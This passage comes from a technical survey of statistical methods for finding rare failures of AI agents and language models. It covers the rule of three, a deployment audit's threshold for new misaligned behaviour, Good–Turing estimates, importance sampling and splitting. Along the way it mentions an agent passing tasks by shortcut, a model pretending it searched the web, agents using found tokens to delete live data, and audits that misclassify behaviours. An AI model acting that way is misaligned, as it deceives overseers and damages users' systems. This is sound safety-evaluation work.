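| Error recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Only 20 of the 94 explanations with enough siblings met the standard, which is a good reason to distrust a diagnosis that a model writes after reading one log. But an error that does not recur may still be real. The search makes three attempts at each task, or nine across three siblings, and an error that occurs in 10% of attempts has a 39% chance of appearing in none of the nine.

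A bigger limitation is that every sibling contains the trigger, so the test can't show whether the agent would also fail without it. For example, the explanation "fails to save the file after a long calculation" would pass the test for an agent that never saves files, even though the calculation has nothing to do with its error. Pairing each sibling with a matching task that lacks the trigger would solve this, but it would double the number of tasks.

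Sound tasks are also hard to generate. Over 1,451 rounds of building, automatic checks rejected 349 candidate tasks, and a reviewing model rejected another 638 that had passed those checks. The most common problem was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. A replay with an edited scene could contain similar flaws, so it needs checking too.

### Tracing a cause back through the log

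Reruns take a lot of compute, and some old runs cannot be restored. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes STRACE, a method for finding causes in the log itself. A language model reads the agent's source code and maps which components pass information to others or control whether others run. STRACE then groups the failed runs by severity and by the order in which components ran, and picks a few representatives from each group.

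For each of these, STRACE starts where the error became visible and follows the map backwards, discarding steps that could not have influenced the error. If a code tool crashes at step 50, for instance, STRACE may trace the crash to a planning component that chose a wrong parameter at step 5. It then writes a general rule into that component's instructions.

Chang and colleagues tested the improved agents on questions that require several documents (HotpotQA), web tasks (WebArena) and proofs that programs are correct (VeruSAGE-Bench).

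| Benchmark | Original agent | Examples added to the prompt | Best rival method | STRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.0% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 68.5% |
| WebArena | 10.8% | 13.7% | 17.3% | 23.7% |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 42.5% | 39.6% | 47.2% | 58.5% |

Adding examples alone raised the HotpotQA score to 60.0%, so most of the gain there did not require analyzing causes. The VeruSAGE-Bench result is more impressive because adding examples made that agent slightly worse.

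Higher scores show that the new instructions helped, but not that each diagnosis was right. A rule such as "check every parameter before use" could prevent errors unrelated to the one that inspired it. The map also records possible influence, which is weaker than causation. A plan written at step 1 feeds into almost every later step, so it will survive the pruning even in runs where the plan was good.

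STRACE is designed to find the component at fault, which in SOTIF terms is closer to a functional insufficiency than to a triggering condition. An expired credential could appear among the steps it keeps, but STRACE would not single it out. The pruned logs could still reduce the work of replaying runs. If only 6 of 50 steps could have influenced a deletion, a tester can start by changing the circumstances that entered the run at those six.

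## How rare a failure can be and still appear in the log

A tester can replay a failed run or trace the cause of the failure only if the failure is already in the log. Whether a rare failure appears there depends on how often it occurs and how many runs the tester can perform.

Suppose an agent fails in a particular way with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. It avoids the failure in one run with probability 1 − p, and in all of N runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Therefore:

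chance of at least one failure in N runs = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Failure rate | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 tasks, a tester who runs 10,000 tasks has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. Running 30,000 tasks lowers that chance to 5%.

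The same formula gives a limit on the failure rate when a log contains no failures. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ N, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a log of N runs would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3 in 100,000. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6 ÷ N.

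A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One failure in 1 million runs is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000.

### The rule of three on the road

Carmakers faced this limit long before agent developers did. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate was no higher, automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

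The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement on human drivers, the cars would need to drive 11 billion miles. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises such billion-mile estimates from RAND and two companies for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million estimate does not depend on that approximation.

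Waymo has driven almost that far. In September 2026, it reported more than 270 million fully autonomous miles up to the end of June, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers. It did not give a separate fatality rate. Measuring more common harms takes much less driving. In Atlanta, 5.4 million miles were enough for Waymo to report statistically significant results, including 86% fewer crashes with injuries.

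The rule of three strictly applies only to a system that stays the same, and Waymo has changed its software and expanded its service along the way. Agent developers also change their models often, but they can rerun the same sandbox tasks on each new version.

### OpenAI's detectable-incidence threshold

The rule of three assumes that someone will notice a failure that occurs only once, but one strange answer is easy to overlook in hundreds of thousands of conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, allowed for this when they planned an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Before looking at the results, they preregistered a prediction that no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate, the detectable-incidence threshold.

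To calculate the threshold, they assumed that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They accepted a 5% risk of missing a type at least as common as the threshold. Because they allowed for up to ten new types, they divided this risk by ten, leaving 0.5% for each.

The threshold is therefore the rate at which a type has only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That requires 20 expected occurrences; with only ten expected, the actual number would fall below ten 46% of the time. The sample contained about 700,000 conversations, so the threshold is 20 ÷ 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000 conversations.

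The table shows how each requirement affects the threshold for a sample of this size.

| Requirement | Expected occurrences needed | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One occurrence, one type | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| Ten occurrences, one type | 15.7 | 2.2 |
| Ten occurrences, up to ten types | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| The same, but the audit catches only half of the occurrences | 40.0 | 5.7 |

In the last row, the audit still has to catch ten occurrences, so the behaviour must be twice as common. A larger sample can make up for this kind of error, as long as each occurrence has its own chance of being caught.

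A larger log can't make up for an audit that misclassifies a whole type of behaviour. The judge that classified a search for the official fix as routine work might have made the same error 10,000 times. If the audit has a 20% chance of missing a type however often it occurs, the overall risk of missing that type is at least 20%, not 0.5%.

There is little evidence on how sensitive OpenAI's audit is. In a retrospective test, the audit would have caught one earlier misbehaviour, in which a model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence because the behaviour was relatively common. In GPT-5.4's traffic, it occurred 35 times per 100,000 turns, about 12 times the threshold.

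The audit found no new type in GPT-5.4's traffic. Even if its assumptions were correct, a type just below the threshold could occur about 2,900 times in 100 million conversations. The threshold applies to each type separately, so ten such types could together occur almost 29,000 times.

Severe failures may be far rarer. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. If it does, the estimated rate will be at least 1 in 1 million, which is ten times the true rate. They propose oversampling dangerous cases and correcting for the resulting bias.

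### Estimating the chance of something new

OpenAI's calculation needs an upper limit on the number of new types. Good–Turing estimation, which dates from 1953 and is named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs no such limit. It uses the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once:

chance that the next run shows a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of runs

If 12 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in a log of 100,000 runs, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 12 in 100,000. This is because 12 of the logged runs contain a kind of failure found in no other run, so each of them would have shown a new kind if it had come last. If the next run comes from the same source, it should show a new kind about equally often.

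The method can measure the total risk from many failures, even when each one is almost impossible to find. In the earlier example, 1,000 equally rare scenarios together cause one failure in 100,000 runs. A log of 1 million runs would contain about ten failures, almost certainly all different. The Good–Turing estimate would be 10 in 1 million, close to the true remaining risk, even though about 990 of the scenarios have never appeared.

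Fixing those ten failures would reduce total risk by only 1%. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if triggering events have such a heavy tail, carmakers may not be able to afford to find enough unknown hazards to be highly confident of safety.

The estimate is rough, since chance variation in a count of 12 gives a range of about 6 to 21 in 100,000. The theoretical guarantees are much weaker. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case squared error is about 0.62 ÷ N, where N is the number of runs. For 100,000 runs, that is an error of about 250 in 100,000, or 20 times the estimate. Most logs will not be that unfavourable, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about how common the different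 kinds are.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they sample rainforest insects and want to know how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing, which tests software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and each behaviour it produces, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species. In a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six open-source programs, the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing continued.

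Ecologists also estimate how many species remain undiscovered. One common formula squares the number of species seen once and divides the result by twice the number seen twice. If 12 kinds of failure occurred once and four occurred twice, the estimate is 144 ÷ 8, or 18 undiscovered kinds. The formula tends to underestimate. If there were exactly 18, they would share the total chance of 12 in 100,000, so each would occur once in 150,000 runs on average.

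The species approach can also set a limit when testing has found no errors. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the Good–Turing estimate is then an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose an error, because a first error would be a new kind of behaviour. A tester could sort an agent's successful runs into kinds of behaviour in the same way. But if 40 kinds occurred only once in 100,000 runs without failures, the bound would be 40 in 100,000, whereas the rule of three gives 3 in 100,000. The rule of three will often be more useful when runs are independent and failures are recognisable.

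Many fuzzers create new inputs by modifying earlier ones that led to new behaviour, so their inputs are not independent. Böhme's estimates held up despite this. But *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) reports that later research found existing methods significantly underestimate the risk from undiscovered bugs. Agent testers could introduce a similar bias by writing new tasks that resemble ones the agent has already failed.

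### Counting situations instead of failures

Coverage measures show which situations the log contains, regardless of how the runs ended. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) combines categories of scenarios, such as a car cutting in, with tags for relevant details, such as a truck nearby, and checks whether each combination occurs at least n times. A combination with fewer occurrences gets partial credit.

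Suppose a tester wants to run an agent ten times on each combination of five task types and four conditions, or 20 combinations in all. If 18 combinations have at least ten runs, one has five and one has none, coverage is (18 + 0.5) ÷ 20, or 92.5%. The tester can use this figure, unlike a failure rate, to see where to add runs.

De Gelder and colleagues applied their measures to highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. With ten categories and 18 tags, every combination occurred at least ten times, so coverage by this measure was 100%. But only about 75% of the moments in the recordings belonged to any of the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would have raised this to 100%. They warn that a category as broad as "driving on motorway" can produce full coverage while missing important information.

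Full coverage means only that the log contains every condition someone thought to list. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, similarly notes that coverage in clustering depends on how complete the chosen features are. If no tag records a storage bucket's name, coverage can be 100% even when the log has no run in which the name triggers a deletion.

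Longer lists of features produce more combinations than anyone can check. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes and found that 3,702 classes were empty. That was too many to examine in detail, so it looked at pairs of features that never occurred together. A combination may be missing because it is impossible or just because it is rare.

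Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, show how much the choice of categories matters. Treating the problem like collecting a full set of trading cards, they add a hypothetical undiscovered category with a chosen frequency and simulate how many scenarios it takes to see every category at least once with 95% certainty.

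An earlier study with 15 artificial categories needed 2,991 scenarios for an imaginary category that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios, almost exactly what the rule of three predicts. The number rose to 29,986 with 128 categories learned from highD, and to 35,773 with 253. These are approximations, because the full calculation would have required too many simulations. The finer divisions created categories rarer than 1 in 1,000, which took the longest to collect.

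Good–Turing estimates depend on the same choice. Suppose an analyst groups eight of the 12 failures seen once into four pairs, for example by treating deleting the wrong bucket and deleting the wrong volume as the same mistake. Only four kinds then occur once, and the estimated chance of a new kind falls from 12 to 4 in 100,000, although the log has not changed. Analysts should therefore set the rules for what counts as a new kind before they count, as OpenAI's researchers did.

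### Changing conditions and repeated tasks

All these estimates assume that future runs resemble those in the log. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many types of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this variation.

The tester chooses the mix of tasks in a sandbox. If expired credentials cause all of an agent's failures and occur in 1% of sandbox tasks but 5% of real ones, the real failure rate will be five times the sandbox rate. A tester who knows both percentages can correct for the difference, but a tester who hasn't discovered the condition knows neither.

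The estimates also assume that runs are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Suppose 1 task in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the agent fail half the time. If a tester attempts 100,000 different tasks once each, the chance of seeing the failure is 99.3%. If the tester instead attempts 1,000 tasks 100 times each, the chance falls to 9.5%, because most sets of 1,000 tasks don't contain the trigger.

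Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of runs:

effective runs = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task. For rare failures, ρ is roughly the chance that a second attempt fails if the first did. In this example, ρ is 0.5. The table applies the rule of three to 1,000 tasks with 100 attempts each and no failures.

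| Correlation (ρ) | Effective runs | Upper limit on failures per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 0.01 | about 50,000 | 6 |
| 0.1 | about 9,200 | 33 |
| 0.5 | about 2,000 | 150 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 |

If the agent is equally likely to fail on any task, ρ is zero and repeating a task is as informative as adding a new one. A tester who has seen no failures can't measure ρ, so the last row is the safe choice.

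Repetition can distort Good–Turing estimates even more. A failure specific to one task may occur 50 times in 100 attempts, so it does not count as a kind seen once. If every failure in the log repeats this way, the estimated chance of a new kind is zero, although the next new task could easily produce one. Counting tasks instead of runs solves this. If 12 kinds of failure each occurred in only one of 1,000 tasks, a new task has about a 1.2% chance of producing a new kind.

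Running each task a few times can still be worthwhile, because new tasks cost money to build and the agent may pass a dangerous one by luck. Suppose building a task costs as much as nine runs, and the agent fails half the time when the trigger is present. Three attempts per task would then reveal the most triggers for a fixed budget. One attempt would reveal about 31% fewer, and 100 attempts about 87% fewer.

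## Steering simulation toward rare failures

A log without failures contains nothing to mine, and adding ordinary runs soon takes too much compute. The alternative is to change the simulation so that failures become common, and then correct the results for the change.

### Importance sampling

The classic correction is importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the ordinary simulator produces run x, and q(x) the probability that the altered one does. After N runs of the altered simulator:

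estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ N) × sum over all runs of f(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The ratio p(x) ÷ q(x) is the run's weight. A run that the altered simulator produces 100 times as often counts one hundredth as much.

Suppose an expired credential and a usable token each occur in 1% of tasks, independently, and an agent that encounters both deletes live data half the time. The true failure rate is 1 in 20,000. A tester puts each condition into half of the tasks, so a quarter of the tasks have both. To correct for this, the tester gives each run with both conditions a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.25, or 0.0004. If 1,000 runs contain 125 deletions, the estimated failure rate is 125 × 0.0004 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. The typical error is about 8%, and direct sampling would need about 2.9 million runs to be as accurate.

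This tester already knew which two conditions to make common. Without that knowledge, it is much harder to choose a good altered simulator.

### When the altered simulator misses failures

The weighted estimate is right on average only if the altered simulator can produce every failure that the ordinary one can. Suppose a full disk, which occurs in 1 task in 1,000, also makes the agent delete live data 5% of the time. That adds one failure per 20,000 runs, doubling the true rate to 1 in 10,000. If the altered tasks never include a full disk, the estimate stays at half the true rate no matter how many runs the tester adds.

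Making full disks rarer instead of removing them is hardly better, because the estimate is correct only as an average over all possible batches, and a tester has just one. If full disks occur in 1 altered task in 100,000, more than 99.9% of batches of 1,000 runs contain no deletion caused by a full disk, and the estimate is still only about half the true rate. But about one batch in 8,000 contains such a deletion in a task with a valid credential and no token. That run has a weight of nearly 400, so the estimate jumps to about 39%.

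Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. They split the squared relative error of the estimate into two parts:

squared relative error = (1 − r) ÷ (r × N) + d ÷ (r × N)

The first part depends on r, the failure rate in the altered simulator. The second depends on d, which measures how unevenly the alteration amplifies different kinds of failure and is zero if it amplifies them all equally. In the example without full disks, r is 12.5% and d is zero, which gives the 8% error. But d also appears to be zero when a batch happens to contain no full-disk failures. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights in a batch cannot show whether the batch has missed something.

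### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more likely steps. The tester runs the agent until some runs reach the first step, saves their states, and starts many new runs from those states. The tester repeats this for each later step until some runs fail. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 runs for each step.

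| Stage | Starting point | What the tester looks for | Runs that get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New tasks | A login fails | 100 |
| 2 | The 100 saved states from stage 1 | Agent searches files outside its task | 100 |
| 3 | The 100 saved states from stage 2 | Agent tries a token it found | 100 |
| 4 | The 100 saved states from stage 3 | Agent deletes live data | 100 |

Each stage has a success rate of 0.1, so the estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Under ideal conditions, each stage adds (1 − 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009, to the squared relative error. The total is 0.036, which gives a relative error of about 19%. Direct sampling would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision, 70 times as many as the 4,000 used here. Most of the 4,000 runs also start partway through a task, so they take less computation than full runs.

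The ideal conditions include independent runs, but ten continuations from the same saved state are likely to resemble each other. If this reduced the effective number of runs in each of the last three stages from 1,000 to 100, the relative error would be 53%. Direct sampling could achieve the same error with about 36,000 runs, so the advantage over direct sampling would shrink from a factor of 70 to about nine.

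Every path to the failure also has to pass through the chosen steps. If one step is a failed login, the estimate leaves out runs in which the agent deletes live data because it mistyped a volume's name, since no login fails in those runs. The tester can instead replace hand-picked steps with a criticality metric and set each threshold at the value that the highest-scoring 10% of runs exceed. This works only if the metric rises before every kind of failure.

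### Stress tests for aircraft and cars

Aviation and driving researchers have steered simulators toward failures for years. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the random parts of a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. It earns a reward when the simulation ends in a failure and loses some of it for using improbable events, so it searches for the most likely path to a failure. This discourages the unavoidable side collisions that some scenario generators produce.

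In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) tested a prototype system that warns pilots of other aircraft. Their method was significantly better than direct sampling, both at finding near collisions and at finding likely ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018) simulated a car approaching a crosswalk. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found likelier collisions than a tree search did, with fewer simulator calls. Both studies improved the search for failures, but the method returns only examples and does not estimate how often failures occur.

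Dense reinforcement learning also estimates the failure rate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to make dangerous manoeuvres around the car under test. Most moments of driving involve no danger and teach the simulated cars nothing, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined up the rest. They then used importance sampling to correct the estimate for the added danger. In tests that combined a real car on a track with simulated traffic, they reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as it would be with ordinary driving.

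By analogy, an agent tester could let an algorithm choose the tool errors, file contents and messages the agent encounters. The algorithm would need an estimate of how likely each one is in real use.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest of many prompts without steering the model. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows a given behaviour. This measure can distinguish a prompt with a 1 in 1,000 chance from one with a 1 in a billion chance, even if neither has yet produced the behaviour.

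The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set of 100 to 1,000 prompts.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least that high.
4. Extend the line to a smaller share, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

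The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. It implies that −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor (0.75 in this invented example) each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
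| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no failures, but could forecast that one prompt in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across up to three orders of magnitude of prompts, on Claude models from 2024. For requests about dangerous substances, 72% of forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten.

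They also wrote 100,000 system prompts and asked the model multiple-choice questions about its actions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points on questions where no prompt in the test set had raised the probability of the undesired answer above 50%. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because ordinary testing would have found nothing.

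The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, and a forecast based on ten values is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test set. It is also harder to apply to agents. For most of the tests on dangerous substances, the researchers calculated the probability of a specific answer directly from the model's word probabilities. An agent has too many ways to fail for this calculation, so a tester would have to run each task repeatedly. With 100 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, a task with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure would still show no failures 90% of the time. As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues suggest ending sampling early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the riskiest.

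### Making rare outputs common

Several methods from 2026 keep the prompt fixed and change the output probabilities. Yang and colleagues' iterative unalignment trains an altered copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, then applies importance sampling to the copy's outputs. A penalty at every token (a word or part of a word) limits how far the copy departs from the original. Without the penalty, the copy might learn only a few ways of producing the event and sample the others too rarely.

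The researchers tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. They chose mostly harmless events, such as a certain token appearing in the next 50, because their true probabilities can be calculated. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, about 1,100 outputs were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling.

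Training each copy took another 38,400 outputs. Including these, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as direct sampling for those events, but the training isn't worthwhile for common ones. For sequences of three words, the method was less efficient than direct sampling at a probability of 1 in 10,000 but more efficient at 1 in 33,000. Events made of several parts were also harder. When three words could appear in any order, the best overall gain was a factor of 11, because the copy had to cover every order.

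Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, avoid training a copy by using two versions of a model that already exist, one from before safety training and one from after it. They combine the two versions' word probabilities to reverse the effect of the training, and then go further in the same direction until failures become common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back:

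rate at b = rate at a × e^((b − a) × s)

Position −1 is the safety-trained model, 0 is the model before that training, and models at higher positions are more likely to fail. The slope s is how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes. ALE calculates s from the word probabilities of the failures sampled at a, so it needs no second set of labelled runs.

In one test, the failure was code that compared passwords insecurely. At position 4.5, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed, or about 12%. With a slope of 1.6, the safety-trained model's estimated failure rate would be about 1 in 55,000. With a slope of 1.8, it would be 1 in 165,000, so a small error in the slope can change the estimate threefold. In practice, 37 of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of directly measured rates, including some rates of a few in 100,000.

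Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling, and the results show the effect of under-coverage. In one programming task, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs that the safety-trained model wrote. The reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the measured rate, while ALE's extrapolation was 31% too high. However, one of ALE's other estimates was too low by a factor of eight and another was too high by a factor of five, and reweighting was usually closer where the amplified failures covered nearly all the real ones.

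All these tests used short pieces of code and one model, Qwen3-8B. The method also depends on safety training that has already targeted the failure.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues look for rare outputs by repeatedly cutting off a text at some point, letting the model rewrite the rest, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to a score. They demonstrate this on a small model that writes children's stories. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare ones but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

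### Using internal activations

Activations are the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Unlike words, they can change in very small steps, which suits a gradual search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations. It estimates how often a random input makes a chosen token the model's top prediction, for probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Searching the inputs directly often finds no examples of such rare events, so the resulting estimate is zero.

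The new method often beat the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. The models had only one to four layers, and the search relies on a statistical approximation of which activations are realistic. The search also produces a set of activations rather than an input, so a tester would learn how common the event is but not which situations trigger it.

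SCARCE uses activations to measure progress instead. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, estimate how often users get a chatbot to break its safety rules. No obvious number says how close a conversation is to that point, so they take one from the activations of a judge model and use it to set the thresholds for splitting. High-scoring conversations are not all violations, so the method then applies a correction:

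violation rate = high-score rate × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring conversations that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. If 0.1% of conversations score high, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, the estimated violation rate is 0.08%.

For multi-turn conversations, the estimates differed from reference rates by 2.6% on average. But the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%, so the method's accuracy is less certain than the small difference suggests. Violations were also not rare in the underlying data, where between 5% and 25% of the hostile conversations succeeded. The researchers obtained low rates by assuming that as few as 1 user in 1,000 was hostile.

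The correction also needs labelled examples of the failure. When it was fitted to one style of attack, estimates for another style were off by about 42%. Refitting reduced the error to 2.9%. The paper's mathematical guarantee limits how often the splitting estimate will be far too high. Under its assumptions, a twentyfold overestimate has at most a 5% chance. The guarantee does not limit how often the estimate will be too low, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test.

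### Moving the budget to promising runs

Weighted ensemble sampling leaves the model unchanged and shifts computing time among unfinished outputs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses, pause them at intervals, and group them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. They make more copies of responses in the promising groups and give each copy less weight.

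Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished runs look dangerous. Each run has a weight of 0.001, so those ten weigh 0.01 in total. The tester replaces them with 500 copies that weigh 0.00002 each, and keeps 500 of the ordinary runs at 0.00198 each. If 50 of the dangerous copies and none of the ordinary runs end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%.

Because every group keeps its total weight, the estimate is right on average even if the grouping is useless. A failure that arises in the ordinary group still counts, whereas splitting with badly chosen steps would leave it out. But a poor grouping makes the estimate very imprecise. In a test on violent or offensive children's stories, with a true rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best grouping used the model's activations at first and a toxicity score later, and was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. Grouping by the toxicity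 score alone was less than half as efficient as direct sampling.

A gain of 2.2 is far smaller than the gains from iterative unalignment, though it was measured on different, more common events. But the method that produced it needs no training.

### From single responses to agents

None of these works tested an agent that calls tools.

| Work | What it varies | What it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
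| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | Single responses and multiple-choice answers about actions |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs, through an altered copy of the model | Texts of up to 50 tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Outputs, through two existing versions of the model | Short pieces of code |
| Dorman and colleagues | Outputs, through repeated rewriting | Children's stories |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal activations | A single next token |
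| Wang and colleagues | Thresholds based on a judge's activations | Conversations of several turns |
| Liu and colleagues | Share of the budget for each unfinished response | Single responses |

Long texts are a serious problem for methods that alter the model's outputs, because a text's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the altered model makes each token of a dangerous 10,000-token run just 0.1% less likely than the original does, the run gets a weight of about 22,000, and that single run would dominate the estimate.

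Altering the tasks avoids this problem. In the expired-credential example, the agent did not change, so its token probabilities cancel out of the weight. The weight depends only on how much more often the tester included each condition than it ordinarily occurs. This works even if the developer has no access to the token probabilities, but the tester must know how common the conditions ordinarily are. Splitting and weighted ensemble sampling also leave the agent unaltered. They need a sandbox that can save and restore a run partway through, which some agent testers already have.

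### Known failures and unknown ones

The main objection to all these estimators is that they require a definition of failure in advance. Importance sampling needs f(x), splitting needs steps that lead to the failure, and SCARCE needs labelled examples. In SOTIF terms, they measure known hazards (area 2) but do little to reveal unknown ones (area 3). For example, a developer who has never thought about leaked medical appointments can't steer a simulation toward them.

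Steering can even make such a leak harder to find. In the weighted ensemble example, steering reduced the number of ordinary runs from 990 to 500. If the leak occurs in 1 ordinary run in 1,000, the chance of seeing it at least once falls from 63% to at most 39%. Testers can reduce this loss by reserving part of the budget for unsteered runs.

A definition of the harm does not have to include its cause. "The agent deletes live data" mentions neither credentials nor tokens, but a search based on that definition could reveal that both matter. In adaptive stress testing, similarly, users define a collision and the algorithm finds the movements that lead to one. However, the search can use only what the simulator contains, so it could not reveal the token's role if no sandbox task included one.

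The analyst can then add steered runs to the log for mining, as long as they keep the runs' weights. In the altered log from the first example, the failure rate is 12.5% overall and 50% among runs with both an expired credential and a token, so the lift appears to be 4. At the ordinary failure rate of 1 in 20,000, the lift is 10,000. Without the weights, a search might rank this condition below a much less important one that the tester had not made more common.

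Liu and colleagues offer another partial answer for cases where the definition of failure changes after the test. They lowered the threshold at which a story counted as toxic, which made toxic stories more than six times as common, and reused the old samples. Weighted ensemble estimates that used activations in the grouping were off by about 1% to 2%, while two methods that had steered the model toward the original event were off by about 60%. A developer who later realises that another outcome is harmful could therefore recheck old runs, if the sampling had not concentrated on the first definition.

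Testers can also steer without defining a harm. Dorman and colleagues distinguish estimating how likely rare events are from exploring what they look like, and one quantity they steer by is how improbable a text is under the model. An agent tester could generate improbable runs in the same way and have people read them. Most would probably be strange but harmless, and a leak in an ordinary, polite email might not look improbable.

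## Whether mining finds more than hand-built evaluations

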